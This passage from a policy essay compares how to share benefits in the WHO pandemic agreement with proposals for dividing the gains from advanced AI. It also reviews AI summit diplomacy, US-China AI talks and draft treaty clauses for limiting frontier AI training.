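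Unlike the countries that made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent, the poorer countries in these talks can still withhold their signatures. The resolution adopting the agreement, WHO (2025), opens it for signature only after the World Health Assembly has adopted the annex. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*. So governments have postponed the division of benefits, but they have also made the rest of the agreement wait for it, and for now none of it binds anyone.

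Member states were supposed to finish the PABS annex by May 2026. On 22 May the Assembly gave them another year (Buder, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, 2026). After a further round of talks ended on 13 November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the target. Brazil's ambassador, who co-chairs the talks, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026).

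The African countries have proposed that each country or region keep control of its own samples and data. Companies would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before getting access. The European Union would build on existing laboratories and databases, with more flexible conditions. It warns that strict obligations from the earliest stages of research could slow the work and lead companies to avoid the system.

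Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that Algeria, speaking for the African countries in November, rejected a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience". A few delegations told Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, after the September round that there was no reason to rush, given the stakes.

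Holding out has already brought some gains. More than 80 countries submitted draft contracts in December 2025, and the May 2026 decision expressly requires negotiators to develop legally binding contracts. Buder thinks this leaves less room for a system that relies on voluntary contributions.

How much more poor countries can win depends on whether anyone needs their pathogens. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that withholding samples and data gives no reliable leverage, because companies can get them elsewhere. A virus that crosses borders soon reaches a country willing to publish its sequence. Love would impose the duty to share benefits when governments authorise and buy the products. That would be easier to enforce, but the most valuable markets are mostly in rich countries. A poor country that refuses to authorise a vaccine mainly harms its own people, so Love's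 plan would depend on the generosity of the countries that now resist binding terms.

Pakistan's delegate replied to the same objection in November that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access. Withholding samples has also worked before. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples, complaining that companies used them to make vaccines it couldn't afford. In 2011, WHO members agreed on a system for influenza under which manufacturers promise to share vaccines and other products. But that took more than four years, and laboratories may depend less on physical samples now.

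Poorer countries would probably have gained little by refusing in May 2025 to adopt any text without the annex, since they can still refuse to sign. The talks had already missed a deadline in 2024, and a second failure might have ended them. By adopting the main text, these countries secured the parts everyone agreed on and kept their leverage over the rest.

Keeping that leverage delays the agreement. If the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027 and ratification takes two more years, the agreement will take effect about four years after its adoption. If the risk of a serious pandemic is 2% a year, there is about an 8% chance that one will start before then. It would also harm the countries that are holding out, but they waited so long for Covid vaccines that they may reasonably doubt an agreement without the annex would have protected them.

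## Whether to divide the gains from advanced AI before or after its dangers are controlled

Governments negotiating over pathogens know roughly what they are dividing, because vaccines and tests already exist, but nobody knows how much wealth or power advanced AI will produce. Some people therefore think governments should control the dangers first and divide the gains afterwards. Others think some agreements on sharing are possible only while the outcome is unknown.

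### The case for waiting

A pact against catastrophe may have to be finished quickly, and every extra issue gives the talks another way to fail. If negotiators have an 80% chance of settling any one issue, independently of the rest, they have only a 41% chance of settling all of four issues. Adding issues can also help, as it did at Helsinki, but only if each side has something the other wants.

Terms agreed now could also be badly wrong. A treaty might divide the income from chatbots, even though most of the wealth later comes from robots. It would also bind people before they had thought much about the future they wanted, which the long reflection is meant to avoid.

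Sharing might also become easier later. If the world economy grew a hundredfold, giving away 1% of its output would distribute as much as the whole world produces today. But rich countries are already many times richer than they were a century ago, and they still give well under 1% of their national income in aid.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses a more general argument for waiting. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up research so much that, for example, a century of progress happens in a decade. According to the argument, people should work on controlling superintelligence now and leave other questions, including how to divide the gains, until later. If they keep control, they can ask the superintelligence how to divide the gains, and if they lose it, they won't be able to divide them at all.

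MacAskill and Moorhouse think some problems can be left for more advanced AI to solve. Searching for new medicines by hand has limited value if AI will soon do it far faster. But other problems may arrive before the AI that could help with them. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and that group would then control any superintelligence built there. Treaties can also take years to negotiate, even with excellent advice.

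Waiting to divide the gains is harmless only if nobody takes them in the meantime. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement not to send probes to settle other star systems, at least for a time or without widespread approval. This would stop the first country to get there from taking everything, while leaving the division to be decided later.

### Deals that are possible only early

A homeowner can buy fire insurance only before the fire. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly anything a person can.

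In Forethought's main example, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough power to take nearly everything. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Forethought assumes that both governments value each tenfold increase equally, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. A guaranteed 100 units, two tenfold steps above 1 and two below 10,000, would therefore be worth as much to each government as the gamble. Both would prefer an even split, which would guarantee each of them 5,000.

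Under the same assumptions, much smaller promises also help a great deal. The table shows what happens if both governments promise in advance that the winner will give the loser a share of its 10,000 units.

| Share promised to the loser | Winner keeps | Loser has | Guaranteed amount each would find as good beforehand | Cost to the winner of paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
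| 1% | 9,900 | 101 | about 1,000 | 100 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 1,001 | about 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,001 | about 5,000 | 5,000 |

Before the race is decided, both governments prefer any of these promises to none. Afterwards, the winner no longer needs the insurance and the loser has nothing to offer in return. The winner would then refuse to make a new promise and would want to break an earlier one, which is the commitment problem again. The smaller promises may be the best to try, since a 1% share makes each side's prospects ten times better and the winner gives up little by honouring it.

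A deal also becomes harder to reach as the odds become more uneven. A government with a 90% chance of winning would insist on at least 40% of the total, and one with a 99% chance would insist on at least 91%. Forethought shows that, in this model, waiting reduces the expected gains from a deal whatever the odds are now. Suppose the favourite's chance is 90% today and will be either 81% or 99% next year, with equal probability. After each side gets the least it would accept, about 6,000 units are left to bargain over today, compared with an average of about 4,600 next year.

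These results depend on how governments value resources. A government that cared equally about every unit would value the gamble at 5,000 units, so it would gain nothing from an even split. The results also depend on the two sides roughly agreeing on the odds. If each believed it had a 95% chance of winning, each would demand about 6,300 of the 10,000 units, and no split would satisfy both. Leaders who have staked their reputations on winning a race may well be that confident.

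A country with no AI industry gets little from this kind of deal because it knows it won't win. In the model, a country with a 1% chance of winning would settle for about 1.1 units. Forethought argues that sharing between great powers would leave the future more diverse than one power's dominance would. That seems right, but a future divided between the United States and China could still leave everyone else dependent on their goodwill.

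The deal could also make survival more likely. Without it, losing the race means losing almost everything, so both governments are tempted to take shortcuts on safety. If the loser could count on 1,000 units, that temptation would be weaker. Someone who cared only about preventing catastrophe would then have a reason to discuss sharing early.

Not knowing how much there will be to share need not prevent a deal, since the parties can agree on percentages. Forethought points out that uncertainty about the total can even create opportunities for trade. Suppose Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if AI makes the world very rich, and 10 if it doesn't. Bob dislikes risk more than Annie does. He might promise her 30 units in the rich future in return for 8 in the poor one, and both would prefer this to having no deal.

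### What could hold a winner to its promise

Courts could enforce some private deals, although many legal systems restrict contracts that sign away future income. Nobody can take a superpower to court in the same way, so Forethought looks for other ways to enforce agreements.

The United States and China could grow at the same pace, each ready to retaliate if the other pulled ahead. This works only if each can see what the other is doing, no single act of cheating is decisive, and both care enough about the future. They could instead build AI systems that enforced the deal even against the government that owned them, or jointly create an impartial military force under AI control. Inspectors would have to confirm that these systems worked as promised.

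A more modest deal might cover only resources that will be useful in the next 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its members didn't know how valuable the continent would be. But whichever side was stronger when the 20-year deal came up for renewal would get better terms, and both sides might start racing again as the date approached.

Forethought is unsure that any of this would work, though more hopeful than not. A reader who commented on the newsletter version, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, objected that powerful parties have often broken their deals. The objection is stronger here because the deal has to be signed before anybody knows who will win, and the most promising ways to enforce it depend on advanced AI and will still be untested then.

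### Safeguards against rash deals

In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Forethought worries that people could give up their claims to AI wealth in the same way, when they might no longer be able to earn the money back by working.

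It suggests that anybody entering such a deal should first prove that they understand it, perhaps by passing a rigorous test. But it is hard to decide what counts as understanding. People already disagree about this when a patient asks for euthanasia or wants to donate an organ.

A cap on how much of their eventual share anyone could stake would limit the damage from bad decisions. With a 10% cap, for example, even a very foolish deal would leave them with 90%.

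Courts or other arbiters could also void a deal that was clearly unwise when the parties made it. They would have to distinguish mistakes from bad luck. A homeowner whose house never burns down may regret paying for insurance, but buying it was sensible. Courts can already cancel contracts made under duress or on grossly unfair terms, and Forethought would allow wider grounds. The parties could also agree in advance to cancel their deal if a future AI model, chosen under agreed rules, judged it badly conceived.

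These safeguards suit individuals better than states. Nobody could make a president take a test, and a superpower would probably not let a judge cancel its treaty. A cap could work for states, however. In the table, a promise of 10% provides about 60% of the benefit of an even split.

### Why workers and poorer countries may have less to bargain with

Workers have a different reason to want an early settlement, since AI could weaken their bargaining power. Suppose a company earns 100 a day with its staff and 20 a day during a strike. It would pay up to 80 a day to end the strike. If AI could keep its earnings at 95 during a strike, the company would pay no more than 5.

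*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument to governments. States rely on their citizens for taxes, work and soldiers, which gives states a reason to educate citizens and listen to them. If AI supplied most of these things, citizens could keep the vote and still lose much of their influence, even if no AI tried to seize power.

Governments that rely on oil money depend less on their people, and their countries often do worse than others at raising living standards. Some writers call the AI version of this "resource curse" the "intelligence curse". *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should tax AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens.

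That paper overstates the comparison by saying that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and long-ruling autocrats had governed both since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. One explanation for such differences is that rulers who fear a revolt spend more on their people. Norway used its oil money well, but it was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil. Norway's example is a reason to set up institutions for sharing AI's gains before the money arrives.

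Poorer countries could lose leverage in a similar way. Those that sell services such as call centres and data labelling would have less to withhold if AI did the work. Countries with important minerals or cheap energy might keep more of their bargaining power, since data centres and robots would still need both. People in poorer countries also can't vote in a rich country's elections for a government that promises to share the gains, as its own citizens can.

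*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, raises several objections to the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. Even without wages, people would still own capital, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned their own income, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the money to humans. A few people ending up with most of the power is a likelier danger than everybody losing it. And because the change would be gradual, people could respond to problems as they appeared, perhaps with AI's help.

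These objections are more reassuring to people who own shares than to those who don't. A worker with no savings, or a country with no AI companies, would benefit from a tax on AI only if whoever controlled the tax chose to help. The notes accept that states could lose their incentive to serve ordinary citizens. Responding later works only if the people losing out still have enough power to force a response.

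They may use that power sooner than pessimists expect. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing the forces that worsen disempowerment but not those that would resist it. People interpret a technology before it arrives, organise for or against it, and sometimes change its course, so the largest upheavals might come from the expectation of advanced AI.

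American politics provides some support for this. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public a 50% stake in the country's largest AI companies. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, reports that the bill's fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion and initially pay each American about $1,000 a year. Tilo (2026), in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*, reports that most Americans polled supported making AI companies hand over half their stock.

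If the bill became law, ownership would be harder to take back than a promise of future help. It would still need courts able to enforce the transfer and managers independent of the companies and the government of the day, and the payments would go only to Americans. A public that received a dividend from AI companies might also become less willing to restrict them, so sharing the gains first could make the dangers harder to control. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for insurance against regulation, among other things.

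### Promises by companies

AI companies could commit to sharing their gains without waiting for governments. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that companies promise in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. A shorter paper of the same name (2019) defines a windfall as profits that a company couldn't earn without a breakthrough in AI that transformed the economy.

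Suppose a company promises half of its annual profits above $500 billion. It pays nothing if it never earns that much, but owes $750 billion in a year when it earns $2 trillion. A company that sees a 1% chance of earning $2 trillion in a given year would put the expected cost at only $7.5 billion. The low expected cost makes the clause much easier to sign before the profits arrive, for the same reason that the two governments in Forethought's example would rather make promises before the race is over.

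*Democratising AI* (2023) presents the clause as a middle way for cases where taxes may not be enough because a few companies have captured enormous profits. According to the paper, one aim of sharing profits is to avoid widening the gap between countries that lead in AI and those that lag behind. A tax normally benefits the country that collects it, whereas the clause could pay people anywhere. Because companies can sign it without a treaty, it need not slow talks on safety.

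In *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*, O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that the windfall clause would be a contractual commitment. To enforce it, somebody would need a clear right to sue, and auditors would need to be able to trace profits moved to subsidiaries by the company that signed it. The courts would also have to be stronger than the company, which they might not be if it earned a large part of the world's income.

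A promise of this kind can change before there is any windfall to share, as OpenAI's did. The company once capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. When it restructured in 2025, it dropped the cap, and the nonprofit instead received a stake of about a quarter of the company, which could still be worth a great deal.

Competition may discourage companies from signing, because investors could prefer a rival that hadn't promised away part of its profits. This problem would largely disappear if all the leading companies signed together or governments required them to. Who spends the money also matters. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* objects that a clause leaving the windfall under a chief executive's control would move profits from a broad group of shareholders to one person. It would be safer to have an independent body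 control the money.

### Paying countries to join a safety pact

In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen suggests that the United States could offer other countries money, monitored access to advanced models, military protection or a say in decisions, in return for commitments on safe development. Under O'Keefe's related proposal, "Chips for Peace", a coalition of states would regulate dangerous AI at home and share benefits to compensate members for the burden of regulation.

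If a safety pact needs countries that would otherwise refuse to join, paying them is part of controlling the danger, as it was with the ozone fund, and negotiators don't have to choose between safety and sharing the gains. But the coalition would spend its money where it bought the most safety. A middle-income country that could host a forbidden data centre might get a large payment, while a much poorer one whose electricity supply was too unreliable to run one got nothing.

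Justen warns that this could also encourage countries to speed up their AI programmes to have more to bargain with. Some of the benefits could be dangerous in themselves. The American "Atoms for Peace" programme, which shared civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s, may have helped nuclear weapons to spread.

Justen distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. Access to a medical AI model would improve a country's hospitals without changing the balance of power much, whereas a veto over how the most advanced models are used would change it a great deal. Persuading China to stop its most advanced AI development would probably require sharing power. Otherwise China would make a major concession and still depend on American goodwill.

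How such a bargain could be enforced depends on which benefit is shared. A country can easily tell whether it has received money, and the giver can't easily take it back. But the giver can end access to an AI model at any time, so it could punish a country that breaks the safety rules but could also cut off one that follows them. Inspectors could check both sides, and a neutral party could hold a deposit that either would forfeit by cheating. The parties could also move in reversible steps. For example, China might pause its programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States stopped sharing.

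All of these tools could fail if one country came close to a decisive advantage and could break its promises with few consequences. Justen leaves that problem unsolved. Other governments might refuse a good deal simply because they expected a country to reach that position.

### How long sharing can wait

How urgent it is to divide the gains depends partly on what the safety pact does. A pact that stopped progress towards superintelligence, as MIRI's draft is meant to, would also delay anyone finding out who would win the race to build it. The great powers could discuss sharing the gains during the halt with less risk that one of them would pull ahead. The halt would protect workers less than it protected the great powers, because companies could keep replacing workers with AI systems that the pact allowed.

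A pact that only required testing and incident reports would not stop the race to build advanced AI, so one country could take a decisive lead before talks on sharing the gains had begun. Under such a pact, the United States and China should probably promise each other a small share of the gains early, perhaps 1% or 10%, in a separate document so that a dispute over it couldn't delay the safety rules. Poorer countries have little chance of winning the race, so they would have to ask for their share while others still needed their signatures, workers or minerals.

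## Narrow and broad agendas in AI diplomacy since 2023

Governments have not yet signed a binding pact against AI catastrophe, so there is no example of one expanding to other issues or stalling. Since 2023, however, they have held a series of large meetings on AI. The first was mainly about the dangers of the most advanced systems, and the later ones covered much more. The texts from these meetings required almost nothing of the governments that signed them, so they are weak evidence of what would happen to a treaty. But they give some idea of which aims attract governments and which put them off.

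### Five meetings

| Meeting | Main subjects | Who endorsed the main text | Most concrete results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Dangers of the most advanced AI | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | A scientific report on the risks, and a plan for governments to test models, which China did not join |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU, then ministers of 27 countries and the EU, without China | A network of safety institutes, and safety promises by 16 companies |
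| Paris, February 2025 | Access, jobs, energy use, the public interest and investment | About 60 countries and organisations, including China but not the United States or Britain | Funding pledges |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access, skills, science and development | About 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and Britain | Voluntary programmes |
| Geneva (United Nations), July 2026 | Opportunities, digital divides, safety and human rights | No declaration to sign, but open to all UN members | A summary by the two chairs |

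The Bletchley Declaration warned that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but it didn't require anyone to stop or limit anything. It also mentioned fairness, privacy, human rights and help for developing countries, so even the narrowest of these texts was broader than a survival agreement. The Council on Foreign Relations credits the summit with giving governments a shared vocabulary for the risks and making AI safety a matter for coordinated action.

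The most specific promises were those companies made in Seoul. Sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu, said they would decide what level of severe risk was intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. They also promised to publish their plans for doing this before the Paris summit, and most did. But each company set its own limits, and nobody had the power to penalise one that broke them.

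France centred the Paris summit on investment and the public interest. The final statement called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI and dealt with safety mainly by noting the earlier commitments. India, the next host, focused more on poorer countries, and the New Delhi declaration supported voluntary programmes to spread AI tools, train workers and connect scientific institutions.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance had the widest agenda and membership. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, under a 2024 agreement called the Global Digital Compact. More than 2,000 people took part in the first session, according to *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas* (Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier, 2026). Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) describes the Dialogue as the UN's first universal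 platform for discussing AI governance, but stresses that it is not a regulator. Much of the discussion was about the gap between the AI powers and everybody else. As Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out, the United States and China have most of the advanced chips and computing power.

### Did a wider agenda attract governments or repel them?

The number of governments that signed each summit's declaration reflects whom the hosts invited as well as the agenda. Signatories doubled between Bletchley and Paris and rose again in New Delhi as the agenda widened. The agenda also widened in Seoul, but the number of leaders endorsing the declaration there fell to ten because the leaders' session was small.

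Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement. Britain said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. The American government gave no detailed reasons, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill a growing industry. The two governments' complaints seem to have been nearly opposite, since Britain wanted more about security and the United States feared more rules.

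Britain and the United States had also changed government since the Seoul summit. Labour came to power in July 2024, and Donald Trump returned to the White House three weeks before the Paris summit. The US administration that refused to sign in Paris was therefore not the one that had signed at Bletchley, and it might have refused the Bletchley text too.

The United States and Britain both signed in New Delhi, although the agenda was about as broad as in Paris and the Trump administration and Labour were still in office. So breadth alone can't have kept them from signing in Paris, and neither can the change of government. Britain's stated reason doesn't fully explain its behaviour either, because the New Delhi text was hardly stronger on national security. Some observers suspected at the time of the Paris summit that Britain was following Washington, which the British government denied.

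The American delegation signed the declaration in New Delhi even though its leader, Michael Kratsios, said there that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The delegation most likely signed because it objected to none of the declaration's requests. It may also have wanted to please the Indian hosts.

The breadth of the agenda doesn't explain China's choices either. It signed at Bletchley, declined to join the ministers' statement in Seoul, and signed again in Paris and New Delhi. The Bletchley and Paris texts both mentioned human rights, which Bayer would leave out of a pact. Governments can evidently accept contested values in a declaration, but they may be more careful in a treaty, where others could hold them to the wording.

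The safety content became weaker after Seoul, and people who favour a narrow agenda could blame the extra topics. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that wants AI's benefits shared widely, was among the critics of the Paris text. UKTN (2025) reports that the institute complained that the declaration included no tools to hold technology companies accountable for harm. The institute also warned of a growing gap between what the public expects on safety and what governments are doing. Someone can therefore want a broad agenda and still think Paris neglected safety.

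But a summit on safety alone might have produced just as little in February 2025, for other reasons. France wanted investment for its own AI companies. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released an unusually cheap and capable model a few weeks earlier, which made several governments more anxious about falling behind. And the new American administration had already revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety.

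The Seoul summit also gives reason to doubt that breadth was the main problem, because it added innovation and inclusion to the Bletchley agenda and still produced the strongest safety promises of the series. Much of the scientific work also continued outside the summits' main texts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the report on AI risks that governments commissioned at Bletchley, and its full editions came out shortly before the Paris and New Delhi summits.

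The Bletchley summit's emphasis on danger did not stop later hosts from raising jobs, energy and access, and the agenda had widened within fifteen months. This is weak evidence against the view that agreement on survival alone limits wider cooperation. It also gives little support to the view that such agreement is a first step, because governments did not reach those subjects through trust or institutions built at Bletchley. France and India raised them because they cared about them, and the promises that followed were weaker than those companies had made in Seoul.

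Like the Helsinki Final Act, the later declarations cover many aims and require little, but they lack its review meetings. The UN Dialogue could come to play a similar role to those meetings, since it is due to meet again. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, see it as a rare opportunity while other ways of cooperating are shrinking. But its chairs can only summarise the discussion, so delegations have little reason to fear difficult questions.

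### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. American officials raised the misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about restrictions on China's access to technology. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the agreement in their written accounts.

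Trump and Xi returned to the subject in 2026. After Trump visited China in May, a Chinese spokesperson confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two sides committed in writing to a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and to creating a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) gives the American wording, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the nearly identical Chinese version.

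Neither commitment limits what anyone may build. The incident channel resembles the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in 1963, which removed no weapons. It could still help if, for example, an AI agent running on American computers broke into a Chinese power company, because officials could use it to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs but analysts valued the working groups it established.

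The two accounts differ slightly on what to call the technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese government still called it AI in its account. This mismatch is a reason for some caution about remarks on weightier matters.

Those remarks differed more than the written texts did. At the White House, Xi urged that AI remain under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump had also called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China, and Chinese state-backed media had dismissed warnings from the head of Anthropic as fearmongering meant to help the United States.

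In November the two leaders met again at a Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again asked for human control. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced what sounded like a real agreement that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI.

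But Bessent described the agreement loosely. In the television interview quoted by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and later that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved. A drone that chose its own target in a minor skirmish would break the first rule but might not break the second. AsiaOne cites no written text from either government. The nuclear promise of 2024 covered only one decision, but both governments had put it in writing.

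The AI talks have stayed separate from the dispute over chips, although chips might have given the two sides something to trade. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said competition would not affect the military understanding. He also said China had ordered few of the second-tier chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to make its own. If that continues, offering chips will secure less Chinese cooperation on safety in a few years than it would now.

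In treaty terms, the 2026 talks were fairly broad, covering benefits as well as risks, but had almost no depth. They went from an agreement to talk, in May, to a dialogue and an incident channel in September. This fits the first small steps of the route MIRI suggests. The next steps on that route, such as advance warning of large training runs, would require each government to reveal something it would rather keep secret. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

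### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 after Miami. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
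- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

The first three guardrails are meant to prevent disasters, and outsiders could check at least the second and third by finding out whether a company reported an incident within a week or let inspectors in. The fourth combines protection against misuse, which belongs in a survival agreement, with a positive aim that doesn't. But nobody would have a duty under that aim, so a government could claim to have complied by pointing to one hospital that used AI to read scans. None of the guardrails mentions sharing AI's gains between countries.

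Burnham offered other governments the help of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. This is a modest benefit for a country with no such institute, and some officials there would come to want the cooperation to continue.

Burnham's model is the last British presidency of the G20, in 2009, when Gordon Brown brought the members together behind tighter financial regulation, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis. But Brown acted after a crash that had already hurt every member, whereas Burnham is trying to get agreement before a disaster. He can still point to a recent cyberattack on the British department that pays pensions and benefits, in which the government suspects the attackers used AI.

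Enikos lists the obstacles as American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreements within the British government and warnings from technology companies. Trump had spoken against global regulation eleven days before the announcement. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block any text, but a smaller group of willing countries would leave out the governments that matter most.

The broadest part of the proposal may be the first to be dropped. Britain's immediate aim in the G20 is agreement on technical standards, and the institute is to publish details before the Miami meeting. Engineers can write a standard for testing whether people can shut a system down, but not for whether it is a force for good. If the talks produced only the standards, a compact that began with broader aims would end up close to a survival agreement.

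The worry that a narrow agreement will become a ceiling also applies to domestic law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI law, although members of parliament are pressing for stronger oversight at home. A government could use a weak international text, or even the hope of one, as a reason to delay a stronger national law. But Labour promised in 2024 to regulate the most powerful models and had put off the bill several times before anyone proposed the Manchester Compact, so the talks did not start the delay, though they may now serve as an excuse for it.

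The timetable could change too. Barker (2026) notes in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that the Manchester summit is not until November 2027, and suggests that Burnham's plans could change dramatically before then, judging by his first four months in office.

### Clauses for widening, tightening and ending

The proposals for an AI agreement differ in what they cover at the start and in how members could change them later, and the second difference may matter more.

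Bayer's plan and a 2024 proposal by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, both combine a main agreement with protocols. In Bayer's plan, the main agreement covers only catastrophe, and optional protocols would add other goals. CIGI's framework convention would instead start with broad aims, including sharing AI's benefits as well as managing its dangers, and protocols would turn particular aims into firm duties.

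The difference affects what a poorer country could say in later talks. Under CIGI's convention, it could ask why members had written a protocol on dangerous models but none on the benefits they had all promised to share. Under Bayer's, it would have to persuade the members to take up a new subject. A broad preamble gives campaigners a text to quote, though it doesn't guarantee anything, as the disarmament promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed. Governments may also refuse to sign the broad convention or spend years arguing over its wording.

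Global Partners Digital, which campaigns for human rights online, argues that its red lines, such as a ban on social scoring, apply existing human-rights law and so create no new obligations. It proposes no new treaty, but wants the UN Dialogue to include the red lines in its official results and develop them in work between sessions. New prohibitions could then be added without ratification. This approach avoids asking governments for new consent, but it depends on their accepting the group's interpretation of existing law, which governments that use AI to watch their citizens will presumably reject.

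MIRI's more detailed draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues say that members could change both thresholds after the agreement took effect. Members would probably need to lower them to keep the agreement as strict, because better methods get more out of the same computing power. If methods improved threefold each year, a permitted run after three years could match one 27 times as large today. The draft's limits on AI research are meant to slow these improvements.

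Scher and colleagues also expect the council that governs the agreement to add states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development, but they want few parties to have a say over changes so that the agreement can respond quickly. A country with neither would therefore probably remain outside the council. It might receive shared benefits in return for joining the agreement, namely security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

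*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, by Lennart Finke, quotes three conditions that MIRI suggests for ending its agreement: a consensus among experts that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored project to develop AI. These are hard to judge, and none of the arms-control and environmental treaties Finke looked at specified what would count as enough success to end the whole treaty.

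Finke recommends an agreement between China and the NATO countries to cap the computing power used in training runs for five years. AI would still improve under the cap, because developers would find better data and algorithms. Meanwhile, a new organisation would work out the conditions under which members could safely raise the cap. If members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could withdraw with four months' notice if something extraordinary happened. Finke chose four months because that is about how long the fastest builders have taken to complete a large AI data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started one.

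He sees a weakness in any fixed deadline. If companies were confident that members would not renew the limit, they could spend the time before it expired preparing for faster development afterwards.

His conditions could allow for wider aims, though he says little about this. They must address "catastrophic societal developments" as well as rogue AI and misuse, and he suggests that countries might have to publish plans for rapid job losses. An agreement with no clause on fairness could therefore gain one when its members decided how to end it.

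Whether an agreement on survival alone led to wider cooperation would depend on what happened when members disagreed. Suppose that in the fifth year Portugal refuses to approve the conditions for larger training runs unless they include a fund for workers replaced by AI. If the limits on training stay in force until everyone agrees, governments impatient to allow larger runs have a reason to pay for the fund. If the limits lapse when talks fail, those governments can wait, and Portugal gets no fund and loses the protection of the limits.

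| Proposal | How members could change it | Who must agree | What happens if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayer | Optional protocols on new aims | Members that want the protocol | The pact against catastrophe continues |
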